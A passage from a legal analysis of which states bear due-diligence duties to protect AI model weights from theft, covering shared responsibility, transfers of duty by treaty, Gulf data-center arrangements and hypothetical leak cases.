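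Article 47 would rarely apply to a theft of weights, because A, B and C would usually have committed different wrongs. A might have let the developer store its keys carelessly, B might have ignored the provider's weak passwords, and C might have licensed a site without guards. In such cases, the commission says, each state's responsibility depends on its own conduct and obligations. It cites Corfu Channel, where Yugoslavia appears to have laid the mines. Nobody suggested that this reduced Albania's responsibility for failing to warn the ships. Similarly, if D's agents stole the weights from a site that C should have secured, D's responsibility for the theft would not reduce C's responsibility for the poor security.

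The article would apply more easily if the states created a joint body to inspect data centers, because a failure by that body could count as an act of each state. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) gives the Channel Tunnel Intergovernmental Commission as an example of a common organ of this kind. A joint inspectorate could improve security, but a cautious government might avoid joining one if it would have to answer for the other members' inspectors.

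#### How much each state would owe

Nollkaemper and colleagues want the law to protect victims better when separate wrongs cause a single, indivisible injury. They propose that each responsible state owe full reparation unless its contribution was negligible, with a right to recover money from the others. Their proposal is meant to build on the existing rules, but the commission does not recognise it as a general rule.

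Proving causation would be difficult. Suppose State B let a password be stolen, State C left a door unlocked, and thieves could have used either to take the weights. B can argue that the thieves would have come through the door anyway, and C can argue that they would have used the password. If courts accepted both arguments, each state could avoid paying by pointing to the other's lapse. Holding each state fully liable would solve this problem, though it seems harsh on a state whose lapse had little effect.

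Dutch courts have apportioned damages by probability. After Dutch peacekeepers did not let a group of men stay in a UN compound at Srebrenica, the Court of Appeal awarded the men's relatives 30 percent of their loss, based on its estimate of the men's chance of survival had the peacekeepers acted properly. The Supreme Court lowered the figure to 10 percent. A court could similarly estimate the chance that better passwords would have stopped a theft of weights. However, the Dutch courts applied national law, and Nollkaemper and colleagues find no equivalent doctrine in international law.

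Chimni (2020), in *The articles on state responsibility and the guiding principles of shared responsibility*, criticises both sets of rules from the perspective of developing countries. He objects that they ignore differences between strong and weak states and that the guiding principles leave out responsibility shared with multinational companies. His criticism is relevant to data centers, where a small host state could face a claim for the full damage while the company whose system was faulty owed nothing under international law. National courts might hold the company liable, but the host state would first have to find one that would hear its claim.

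### When one state relies on another

One state's diligence does not excuse another's carelessness. Even if B audits the provider's accounts thoroughly, C still has to secure the building. But if C took every reasonable measure and the thieves entered through an account that B had failed to regulate, C would not be in breach just because the theft happened on its territory. Nollkaemper and colleagues stress that another state's wrongful act cannot make a state's lawful conduct unlawful.

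A legal excuse also covers only the state that invokes it. If a missile strike made it impossible for C to guard a data center for several hours, C could plead force majeure, the excuse for events beyond a state's control. Under the guiding principles, C's excuse would not protect A if A had failed to make the developer secure its keys.

A state can't use gaps in its own law as an excuse. The *Alabama* arbitration between the United States and the United Kingdom concerned British-built warships that served the Confederacy in the American Civil War. Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that this definition overlooked a neutral state's obligation to change its laws when they were insufficient. The ships did their damage after leaving British territory, which makes the case a parallel for a home state that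 lets a dangerous model go abroad.

What one state has done can still affect what is reasonable for another to do. Under the Montreux Document, territorial states, which may be struggling with a war, may accept the contracting state's information about whether a company can comply with the law. C could likewise rely on B's recent audit of the provider's remote access. C would need to see the result and have no reason to doubt it, because it could not learn anything about the machines in its own territory just from knowing that B has a cybersecurity law.

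### A duty that everyone leaves to someone else

Critics of shared duties fear that if several states owe the same duty, none will perform it. C might assume that American officials have checked the provider, while those officials assume that C has checked the guards. Each government saves money if the other does the work, and secrecy about the weights makes it hard for either to notice that a check was missed.

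Nollkaemper and colleagues offer a partial answer by distinguishing two kinds of obligation. Most obligations are divisible, meaning each state must perform its own share and can breach that share alone. As occupying powers in Iraq, for example, the United States and the United Kingdom each had to take appropriate measures against looting. An indivisible obligation requires several states to achieve one result together. The European Union, its members and Iceland had such an obligation to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions by 20 percent by 2020, so they would all have breached it if the total had been too high.

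Due diligence over weights would be a divisible duty, since each state would owe only its own effort to protect them. State C could not excuse its failure to inspect a data center by saying that A and B had also done nothing. If the three states instead jointly promised that a model would never leak, a theft would put all of them in breach, including the most careful. Such a promise would give them a reason to watch one another, but few governments would make it about systems they cannot inspect.

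The answer is only partial because it helps assign blame after a theft, while security depends on someone doing the work beforehand. In 2018, four years after participants in the Montreux Document created a forum to help with national implementation, the ICRC reported that the document had raised awareness of states' duties but that full implementation still needed work. This suggests that defining the roles is not enough, and that each government needs a list of tasks that others can check. Sharing the duties may not have caused the delay, since governments also neglect duties they hold alone.

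### A proposed division of tasks

The author devised the following division for the four-state example, and no treaty or court has adopted it. The division assigns each task to the state with the most direct lawful power over the people who must carry it out. The last column shows how far existing law supports each duty.

| State | Before the weights arrive | While the model runs | After a suspected theft | Legal support today |
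|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (developer) | Assess the model's dangers and block its transfer to an unsafe site | Make the developer protect its keys and report when it moves them | Have the developer withhold keys and warn B and C what the model can do | Clear power over the developer, disputed duty |
| B (provider) | Set rules on who may administer machines abroad | Check the provider's accounts and security updates | Have the provider close accounts and preserve logs | Clear power over the parent company, disputed duty |
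| C (host) | License the site and vet its staff | Inspect and defend the building | Secure the site, question staff and arrest suspects | Good for an insider's theft, weaker for a remote one |
| D (where the copy turns up) | Make the theft of weights a crime | Act on warnings about thieves in its territory | Seize copies and arrest thieves | Good once D knows, if due diligence binds states in cyberspace |

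For a dangerous model, A should not let the weights leave until B and C confirm that they accept their tasks. If A is the United States, it would need a new rule or an order to the developer, because the general controls on weights it adopted in January 2025 are no longer in force. For an ordinary commercial model, the developer's security checks and a standard licence for the site might be enough.

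Any list of duties will leave out some tasks. For example, a firm from a fifth country may maintain the network equipment, or the developer may keep its keys in another state. By default, B should handle remote access through the provider's systems, and C should handle anyone who enters the building. A should make the developer disclose where its keys are and inform the government there. Whichever state first learns of a threat should warn the others, as Albania should have warned the British ships.

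The tasks would change with the arrangement. If A and B are both the United States, one government has both sets of tasks and should check the developer's keys separately from its inspection of the provider. If a partner in C runs an air-gapped copy, C takes over most of B's work. A must then do more before the transfer, because it will have little influence afterwards.

The division would also give A considerable power over C, since A could delay a hospital's access to a model by claiming that C's guards were inadequate. C should see the security standard in advance and receive reasons for any refusal. A might object that detailed reasons would reveal weaknesses to thieves, so the two governments would need to exchange them confidentially. They would also have to decide how much C may learn about a model that C might want for itself.

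## Whether a state can hand its duty to another by agreement

The states in the four-state example could write such a division of tasks into a treaty. They could also agree that only one of them has to secure the weights, so that C hosts the data center and A protects it. Governments are largely free to make such agreements among themselves. It is harder to say what happens to a fifth country, E, which took no part in the agreement but whose hospitals suffer when the model leaks.

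Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without its consent. If C already owes E a duty, C cannot cancel it through an agreement with A. In that agreement, A can still give up its own claims against C and promise to reimburse C for anything C has to pay E. States that launch a space object together can likewise divide the cost of an accident only among themselves.

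If two states want a transfer of duty to bind other states, they need those states' consent, preferably before anything goes wrong. Civil aviation has had a system for such transfers since 1997.

### Leased aircraft under Article 83 bis

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, a civil aircraft's state of registry supervises much of its safety. This is awkward when an airline leases an aircraft from abroad. If a Brazilian airline leases one registered in Ireland, Irish officials have to supervise its maintenance and its crew's licences from across an ocean.

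The *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1980), from the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), added Article 83 bis. Under this article, when an operator based in one member state leases or charters an aircraft registered in another, the two states may agree to transfer certain duties to the operator's state. These duties cover the rules of the air, radio licences, certificates of airworthiness and crew licences. The state of registry is then "relieved of responsibility" for the duties it has transferred.

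According to *Safety Aspects of Economic Liberalization and Article 83 bis* (2015), a paper by ICAO's secretariat, states can transfer no other duties under the article. Even these stay with the state of registry until the two governments clearly reassign them. A lease between two companies, however detailed, doesn't reassign them.

Other member states must recognize the transfer once the two governments have registered their agreement with ICAO's council and it has become public, or once one of them has directly told the authorities of the other states concerned that the agreement exists and what it covers. An inspector who boards a foreign aircraft needs to know which government was supposed to certify it, so an ICAO task force recommended carrying a certified summary of the agreement on board. Its draft form has spaces for the aircraft's serial number, the dates of the lease and the duties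 transferred.

Outside states accept all this in advance by ratifying the protocol. The protocol needed 98 ratifications to enter into force, which took almost 17 years. By October 2015 it had 166 parties, and ICAO had registered 365 transfer agreements. The task force wanted ICAO to urge the remaining states not to keep aircraft under these agreements out of their airspace, which implies that those states had no obligation to recognize a transfer.

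Article 83 bis is a good model for moving a duty from the developer's state to the provider's. The state of registry resembles A, which has a formal link to the weights, and the operator's state resembles B, whose company runs the machines. A and B could agree in advance that B supervises the provider's accounts and that A no longer answers for them. This would bring the duty closer to actual control and spare an injured state a long investigation into who should have supervised what.

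Article 83 bis is a much weaker model for relieving C of its duty, because it transfers only the duties that come with registration. The country where the aircraft lands keeps its own powers and duties over the airport, so Brazil could not use the article to make Ireland responsible for policing a Brazilian runway.

The system also depends on the receiving state being able to carry out the duties. ICAO's draft guidance called for the two governments to assess each other's safety before and during the transfer, and explained how to return the duties afterwards. But ICAO has no authority to review the substance of the agreements, so it cannot stop a state from handing its duties to a careless one. A treaty on weights with the same gap could encourage developers to look for weak regulators, as the seabed chamber feared mining companies would.

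### Nuclear material in transit

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is closer to the subject because it is about theft. Its members amended it in 2005, and the amendment took effect in 2016. Under the amended convention, responsibility for physical protection within a state rests entirely with that state. During international transport, a state remains responsible until it has properly transferred that responsibility to another state.

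The transport rule prevents a gap between the sender's protection of the material and the receiver's. A similar rule would suit an air-gapped model that a courier carries abroad on a drive. State A would remain responsible until C accepted the drive, including for a theft at an airport on the way. Most weights travel over a network, so there is no obvious moment of delivery. The two governments would have to choose one, such as when the provider confirms that the encrypted file has arrived intact.

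Nuclear material also leaves the exporting country, whereas a developer that sends weights abroad keeps the original and perhaps many other copies. A could hand over responsibility for the copy in C but would still have to protect the rest. If the model then leaked, investigators might be unable to tell which copy the thieves had taken, because the files are normally identical. An agreement that assigned each copy to a different state would then not help E much.

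Once the material has arrived, the convention strongly supports the territorial basis. The host state has the duty even if a foreign company owns the reactor, and the word "entirely" leaves it little room to pass that duty back to the supplier. Suppliers ask for promises instead. The United States and the UAE signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 2009 that requires adequate physical protection for the material they exchange. If the UAE were careless with American fuel, the United States could complain of a broken promise without having to prove any general duty. A has no comparable right over its developer's weights. An agreement would be more useful to A for creating a duty in C than for transferring an existing one.

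### Transfers and human rights

Human rights law makes it harder for a state to get rid of a duty. In *Matthews v. United Kingdom* (1999), a woman in Gibraltar complained that she could not vote in elections to the European Parliament. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may transfer powers to an international organisation, but held that they remain responsible for securing people's rights after the transfer.

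If the same reasoning covered transfers between states, C could not avoid its duty to patients in its own hospitals by leaving the protection of a dangerous model to A. C could let A secure the model, but it would have to check that A's measures protected those patients. The judgment binds only the United Kingdom and interprets a European treaty, so the Gulf states could at most use it as an argument.

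### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Data embassies raise this question for sites inside the host state's territory. Under an agreement signed with Luxembourg in June 2017, Estonia keeps copies of important government data in a data center there, so that public services can continue if an attack destroys the servers at home. Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, told Euronews (2019) that under the agreement "it's our territory, our jurisdiction".

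According to the government commentary in Luxembourg's Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), the bill to approve the agreement, the data center is not legally an embassy and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations doesn't apply to it. International and EU law govern the agreement, supplemented where applicable by Luxembourg's own law. The site is still in Luxembourg's territory, although Luxembourg has promised not to use several of its powers there.

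Article 3 bars Luxembourg officials from entering the premises without approval from Estonia's representative. Articles 5 and 6 protect the equipment from legal process and treat the stored data as Estonian archives, which Luxembourg may not search or seize.

Luxembourg nevertheless kept the duty to guard the building. Article 4 requires it to take "all appropriate measures" against intrusion or damage, and measures are appropriate if they match the protection Luxembourg gives itself. The commentary adds that physical security will meet NATO standards. In practice, Estonia secures the systems inside. OECD OPSI, an observatory of innovation in government, lists Estonia's Information System Authority as responsible for the data embassy's security, while Luxembourg supplies the government-owned data center.

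The agreement is less clear about a theft in progress. If a technician starts copying files inside the premises, Luxembourg's police can wait at the door, but they need Estonia's approval to go in. The agreement presumes that approval in a fire or another emergency that requires immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. A quiet theft of data probably doesn't qualify. Estonia also has no duty under the agreement to tell Luxembourg about an intrusion, so the police might never learn of it.

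The arrangement can end with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg may then hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's representative. The agreement is unusually careful in providing for a time when Estonia can no longer look after its own interests. If Luxembourg cannot identify a representative, for example because an invader has replaced the government in Tallinn, it must protect the data as well as it protects its own archives until a lawful representative appears.

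Monaco opened a similar site in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Estonia's agreement covers only what the Estonian state stores there. If Estonia's government obtained a model and kept the weights there, the weights would presumably count as its archives. The agreement would not protect a private developer's weights in a rented data center nearby.

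### Bahrain's law and the Saudi draft

Gulf governments have tried to offer companies something similar. Bahrain's 2018 cloud law lets the law of a foreign customer's home country govern the content that customer stores in Bahraini data centers. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published for consultation in April 2025, would go further by offering three kinds of "hub", each a data center or a physically separate part of one. The law firm CMS points out in *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) that "AI" appears only in the draft's title.

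The hubs differ mainly in how the foreign state becomes involved. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) distinguishes a "guest country", which signs an agreement with Saudi Arabia, from a "designated foreign state", which needs only Saudi approval. The table combines guides from three law firms, Clyde & Co, CMS and Pinsent Masons (*Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*).

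| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The guest country, for its own use | A company, for itself or its subscribers | A provider incorporated and approved in Saudi Arabia, for its customers |
| Governing law | The guest country's | The guest country's | For customers' content, the law of the designated foreign state where the customer has its seat |
| Agreement between states | Required | Required | Not necessarily |
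| What Saudi authorities keep | Power to end the arrangement for reasons of safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations end | The same | The same power to cancel approvals, and a right to act against content that could harm Saudi Arabia or another state |

A private hub would resemble Estonia's data embassy. The guest country would also get immunities for its staff, on terms set out in the agreement. The other two kinds of hub are more relevant to a commercial developer.

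Pinsent Masons reports that, for an extended hub, the foreign government would have to guarantee that the operator follows the relevant laws and international best practices, including on cybersecurity. If OpenAI ran such a hub, the United States would be guaranteeing to Saudi Arabia that OpenAI's security met those standards. The guarantee would be a deliberate commitment by the home state, much like sponsorship in deep-sea mining, which the argument for home-state duties lacks under general law. If the developer and the operator came from different countries, Saudi Arabia would have to decide which government to ask for the guarantee.

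The guarantee would add a responsible state, and none of the three guides describes a clause that would release Saudi Arabia. The draft therefore differs from Article 83 bis, under which one state takes over a duty and the other is released from it.

A virtual hub raises a more basic problem, because the designated state may not have signed any agreement. Customers' content would come under the "exclusive jurisdiction, responsibility and liability" of that state's courts and authorities. Content includes software and data, so it almost certainly includes weights. Saudi Arabia can decide not to apply its own law to an American company's weights, but it cannot make the United States responsible for them by passing a Saudi law. If such a model leaked and harmed E, the United States could reply that it had never accepted responsibility, and E could still turn to Saudi Arabia as the host.

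Saudi authorities would keep enough power to make that claim plausible. In a virtual hub, they could act if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing content might harm another state. Having reserved that power, the government could hardly argue that such harm is not its concern.

The termination rules are less generous than Luxembourg's. The law would continue to apply for 120 days after termination, or longer if the notice allowed it, so that customers could move their data elsewhere. That is enough time to delete weights and load another copy in a different country. But a break in diplomatic relations is one of the grounds for termination, and that is when a developer would have most reason to fear seizure. Its protection during those 120 days would depend on a Saudi law that the Saudi government could change.

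The draft does not appear to have become law. The consultation closed on 14 May 2025, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, an undated guide, still describes the law as a draft that is not in force. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy*, a consultancy's survey from July 2026, lists nine new Saudi instruments on AI and data without mentioning the draft, but this is weak evidence because the survey covers measures from 2026. No report of its adoption was known by early December 2026.

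One of the nine instruments is a set of draft cybersecurity guidelines for AI from Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority, open for comment until August. The guidelines cover the whole life of an AI system, including risks from suppliers, but will not be binding. The proposal to let foreign law apply in Saudi data centers is also unfinished.

### Foreign law inside, local police outside

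A host that gives up jurisdiction over data promises not to read it, seize it or apply its own rules to it. The duty to guard a building covers locks, patrols, arrests and, since 2026, air defence. Luxembourg gave up jurisdiction over data but kept the duty to guard the building, which shows that the two can be separated. Similarly, when Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain, who could protect the buildings did not depend on which country's law governed a customer's files.

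Diplomatic law suggests that a host state's promise to stay out of a site may even increase its responsibility for protecting the site from outsiders. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the International Court of Justice found that Iran had failed in its duty to protect the premises. Iranian officials could not enter the embassy without permission, but they still had to keep others out. Luxembourg's Article 4 closely follows the diplomatic rule. A commercial data center does not have an embassy's status unless a treaty grants it, so the precedent applies only by analogy.

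The host's best counterargument is that the territorial basis for its duty depends on its exclusive right to act. If C has agreed to stay out and let A run the inside, C no longer has that exclusive right there, and blaming C for a stolen password would be unfair. This argument is convincing for the systems inside the premises but not for the guards, because A's officials do not gain police powers merely by being allowed into a server room.

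A badly drafted agreement can leave nobody able to act, by barring C's police from entering the data center without giving A's representative the power to arrest anyone. Luxembourg avoided part of this problem by giving no immunity to individuals, so its police can arrest a thief who leaves the data center. A Saudi private hub with immunity for its staff would be riskier, because if a technician with immunity stole the weights, Saudi police would depend on the guest country to waive the immunity or prosecute the technician at home.

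Two clauses would close most of the gap. The guest state could promise to report any intrusion to the host without delay, and it could consent in advance to police entry when its own alarm detects copying. The agreement could limit the police to detaining people and disconnecting machines, and bar them from removing any drives. A host that had asked for these clauses would also be in a better position after a theft, because it could show that it had not chosen to remain ignorant.

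### The Gulf agreements of 2024 and 2025

American and Emirati companies and officials have negotiated security terms for AI in three main arrangements. None is known to transfer a state's duty, and probably none creates a duty to secure weights.

#### The Microsoft-G42 assurance agreement

When Microsoft announced its investment in G42 in April 2024, it said that an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" would govern the companies' work on security, responsible AI and compliance with trade law. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies and is not a treaty. They developed it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments, and Microsoft called it binding and the first of its kind.

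Only the companies are known to be bound by the April agreement. Their contract cannot relieve the UAE or the United States of a duty, just as an aircraft lease cannot relieve the state of registry of its duties. Because the text is unpublished, it is unclear whether either government could enforce it or would learn of a breach. Microsoft's announcement did not mention weights. A month later, Brad Smith said the companies had yet to settle how they would protect weights in a second phase, so the agreement is unlikely to have fully addressed the issue.

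An injured state might still use the agreement as evidence against the two governments. Both helped to shape the security terms, so neither could easily claim that it did not know the partnership was sensitive. If G42 broke the terms and officials in both capitals ignored the reports, the injured state would have a better argument that the governments should have known of the danger.

#### The US-UAE framework

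During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the US and UAE governments agreed on a framework for an "AI Acceleration Partnership". The US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, a four-paragraph press release, describes a "set of joint commitments" to protect critical technologies and says the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which includes Stargate UAE, will meet "robust US security standards".

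These words could support a duty of the host state. If the UAE promised the United States that it would apply certain standards to the campus, failing to apply them would be a breach, and the United States would not need to rely on Corfu Channel. But the commitments are not public. An agreement can be a treaty without being called one, but only if the governments intended to be legally bound. A press release about "joint commitments" is too vague to show that intent, and the framework may well be only a political understanding.

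The release does not mention model weights. "Critical technologies" could include them, though the public debate at the time was mostly about chips reaching China. The release also does not specify who would inspect the campus or who would answer to other countries for a leak. A working group was to start within 30 days to monitor progress. In January 2026, *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026) still described efforts to set up such groups as ongoing, although the source it cites for this dates from May 2025.

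Hussain also reports that the UAE has the Gulf's only export control system for goods with both civilian and military uses, and suggests adding American checks on AI chips to it. The same system could in principle cover weights. The UAE would then use its own law to stop local companies from sending weights to a third country, and the United States would have specific controls to ask about in the working group.

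#### The chip licences of November 2025

On 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and gave a matching approval to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. The security and reporting requirements applied to both companies, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

The department did not publish the requirements. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported the same day that officials were "engaging" with the companies about them and would monitor compliance. The Middle East Institute, a research organisation in Washington, called this a "vague mandate" and urged the department to make the requirements public. Smith told the news site Semafor that Microsoft's licences for the UAE also involved cybersecurity and physical security (*Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for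 Emirati access*, 2025).

Companies owe conditions like these to the US government. The conditions do not bind the UAE or Saudi Arabia, even if those governments helped to negotiate them. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington credited "sustained engagement between both governments" for the approval, but he was describing how the licences came about, not whom they bind. If G42 broke a condition, the United States could stop its supply of chips but could not accuse the UAE of breaking the licence.

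The public statements on the licences do not mention weights either. Rules on guarding the chips and controlling access to them would probably help protect weights in the same building, but a company could account for every chip and still let someone copy a model. The conditions also applied only where a licence was required, and the July 2026 rule on the UAE removed that requirement for G42, at least until April 2027. That rule did not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain's conditions should still apply.

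| Arrangement | Made by | Binding on | What is public | Weights mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-G42 assurance agreement, April 2024 | The two companies, in consultation with both governments | The companies | Its existence and general subjects | Not in the announcement |
| US-UAE framework, May 2025 | The two governments | The governments, perhaps only politically | A short press release | No |
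| Chip licence conditions, November 2025 | The US Commerce Department | G42 and Humain | That security and reporting requirements exist | No |

### What other states would need to know

A secret agreement cannot transfer a duty as Article 83 bis does, because E cannot direct its complaint to the right government if it does not know that the duty has moved. Under Article 102 of the UN Charter, a party also may not rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN organ, including the International Court of Justice. If C had handed its duty to A in a secret treaty and E then sued C before the Court, C could not use the treaty in its defence.

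E needs very few details about a site's security. A public summary could say which state supervises remote access, which supervises the encryption keys and which guards the site, without giving an address, a key's location or a model's name. Aviation's alternative of telling only the states concerned would work badly here, because a stolen model could cause harm in any country, while a leased aircraft flies to a limited number of them.

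The agreement should also transfer only duties that the receiving state can carry out. C can't hand over its police work unless it lets foreign officers make arrests on its territory, which few governments would accept for the sake of a data center.

Publishing the summary would still not oblige E to accept it. By accepting, E would give up a possible claim against C, so it would want something in return, such as A's promise to answer claims before an arbitral tribunal. The simplest way to arrange this for many countries is a treaty open to any state, as in aviation. A non-binding text like the Montreux Document would be quicker to agree and could standardise the summaries, but C could not use it as a defence against a claim.

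Until such a treaty exists, an agreement between A and C can affect E's claim mainly as evidence that C took reasonable care. C can point out that it gave supervision of the keys to a capable government, received regular reports and had no reason to doubt them. A tribunal might well find that this was enough for a small state with few specialists. The defence would fail if the reports had stopped and C had not asked why.

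## How each basis decides five cases of theft or leakage

How weights leave a data center affects which state could have kept them there. A basis for the duty may give a sensible answer for a dishonest technician but a poor one for a remote intrusion. The five cases below are hypothetical, though some resemble incidents that journalists or investigators have documented.

The states are the same as before. The developer is from A, the cloud provider is from B, and the data center is in C, in a building owned by a firm that C's government controls. A copy of the weights ends up in D. The model can help attackers break into hospitals and power grids. A fifth country, E, suffers such an attack and asks which government should have prevented the leak. If the model were less dangerous, E might have no injury to complain about. The cases also assume that due diligence binds all five states, which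 some governments dispute.

D's position hardly changes from case to case. It must act once it knows, or should know, that an illicit copy is on its territory. The comparison is therefore between A, B and C. On the effective-control basis, the duty falls on whichever of them was best able to influence the people who could have stopped the copying.

### An employee of the building's owner

A technician who works for the owner of the building takes a copy of the weights and travels to D.

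C owed the duty on the territorial basis. It also owed the duty on the effective-control basis, because the technician's employer and the guards were in C. C could have known about the risk without secret intelligence, since its government controls the employer and could have asked how the firm checks its staff. It could have ordered background checks and searches at the exits, and sent inspectors to confirm that the firm did them. Its police could also have arrested the technician before he left the country.

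On the nationality basis, A or B owed the duty. B could have asked the provider how it protected its machines from the landlord's staff, and ordered it to lock the machines and encrypt the drives. A could have ordered the developer to put the same requirements in its contract. Either order would have made the theft harder, but neither state could search a technician in C or question his colleagues.

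Four solid-state drives disappeared from the German software company SAP's data center in Walldorf in November 2022, and an SAP employee later bought one of them on eBay, Data Center Dynamics reported. SAP considered the site secure, but an investigation found that nobody physically checked people leaving it. That drive held personal records of more than 100 employees, although SAP said it had no evidence that such data had left the company on the drives. It was reportedly the fifth time in two years that drives had gone missing from SAP's European data centers. Because the data center was in Germany and SAP is a German company, every basis would assign the security duty to Germany.

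The answer changes if the thief works for the developer. In October 2026, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. The charges are unproven and concern eavesdropping, not theft of weights. But if an engineer in A copied weights from a machine in C, A would have had more control than C over the theft, because A could have made the developer restrict the engineer's access and its police could arrest the engineer.

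A might still not have known that the developer was careless. Five people told the newspaper that some OpenAI staff had raised security concerns internally since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. A government would learn of such warnings only if an employee reported them or the law required the company to do so.

### Intruders in the provider's systems

Intruders get into administrative systems that the provider runs from B, and through them they copy the weights in C.

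The territorial basis still points to C because the weights were there, but C could have learned very little. Its officials might have seen encrypted traffic leaving a busy data center, as they would on any other day. C could have ordered the provider to have local staff approve remote work on the machines, and could have disconnected the machines once alerted, but it couldn't inspect the systems in B.

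A second territorial argument points to B, because the intruders used systems on its territory to harm other countries. Most governments that accept cyber due diligence had this kind of situation in mind. B could therefore owe a duty even if a foreign company ran the systems. The provider's nationality and effective control also point to B.

B has the powers it would need, because a provider state can decide who administers a system even when the administrators live abroad. In 2025, the United States passed a law barring anyone based in China and other adversarial countries from accessing the Pentagon's cloud systems, after learning that Microsoft had used engineers in China to service them, ProPublica reported. However, this law protects the American government's own data, and B might be slower to protect a developer from A.

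It is less clear what B could have known. Pentagon officials failed to notice Microsoft's arrangement for nearly a decade. According to ProPublica, a security plan that Microsoft gave the Defense Department did not mention its foreign engineers, although Microsoft says it disclosed the practice. If a defence ministry can miss this about its own supplier, a civilian regulator could miss it too. B could fairly say that the provider had misled it, but only if it had asked the right questions, such as who could log in, before accepting the provider's security plan.

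Other countries depend on B's oversight. Uren (2024) points out that the hackers who broke into Microsoft's cloud in 2023 read the email of senior British officials as well as American ones. The British government could not send inspectors into Microsoft's American offices, and E would likewise be unable to send them into the offices of B's provider.

A could not have inspected the provider either, but it could have ordered the developer to demand the provider's audit results or to use confidential computing. It could have enforced that order by fining the developer or barring it from using the provider. A would be most at fault if it knew the provider had a poor record and still let the developer send a dangerous model there without extra protection.

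### A partner that passes the weights on

The developer gives the weights to a partner in C under a contract, with A's approval. The partner then sends a copy to a company in D. Nobody has broken in, and the partner may not have violated C's law if C has no export controls on weights.

The territorial basis points to C. So does effective control at the time of the leak, because the partner and its machines were in C. Before the delivery, however, A had more control than C, since A could have refused the export or required hardware that the partner couldn't open. The developer's nationality also points to A. The provider's nationality points to C if the partner counts as the provider. Otherwise this basis doesn't apply, because the partner runs the model without a cloud provider.

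C could have known who the partner's customers and investors were. It could have required the partner to get a permit before sending weights abroad, and could prosecute a breach. A can also require the partner to ask for permission. According to Mayer Brown, the American order to Anthropic in June 2026 covered re-exports, meaning shipments from one foreign country to another. But the partner's managers are in C, so A can enforce such an order mainly by cutting off future supplies.

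Secrecy makes it hard for E to judge A's efforts. The US Commerce Department does not publish its letters telling a company that a particular export needs a licence, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). If A had used such a letter to restrict what the partner could receive, E would know only if A or the developer disclosed it.

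#### The Mistral leak and the Mythos incident

The closest documented case involving weights is a leak from the French developer Mistral in early 2024. The files of an unfamiliar model, miqu-1-70b, appeared on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had released an old Mistral model. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Mensch did not ask for the files to be removed and joked that whoever posted them might credit the company.

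The developer was so relaxed about the leak that no government had much reason to complain. The leak still shows that a partner's promise depends on the conduct of every employee who can reach the files. The leaked copy also carried a watermark. If a developer marked each partner's copy differently, investigators could tell which copy had leaked and which states had been responsible for protecting it.

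In April 2026, a group of unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, reportedly on the day Anthropic announced it. They got in partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond an outside vendor's systems (TechRadar, *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*).

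"Leaked" is misleading here because the group used the model but is not reported to have copied the weights, so Anthropic could still shut it out. If the contractor had been a partner in C with its own copy, the effects of the same lapse could have been permanent. Anthropic had restricted Mythos to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. A should therefore also ask about a partner's staff and contractors when it approves the partner.

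#### What the United States had heard about G42

An allegation about G42 is closer to the hypothetical case but does not involve weights. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 gave technology to the Chinese company Huawei, and that China used it to extend the range of air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* adds that it was unclear whether G42 knew of the military use and that the UAE may not have broken any laws. G42 called the claims "false and defamatory", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025).

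American officials also feared in 2023 that G42 could become a channel for American technology to reach China, according to The Decoder's account of a New York Times investigation. If G42 received a leading model and passed it on, the United States could hardly claim, given these reports, that it had no warning, even if the warning was disputed.

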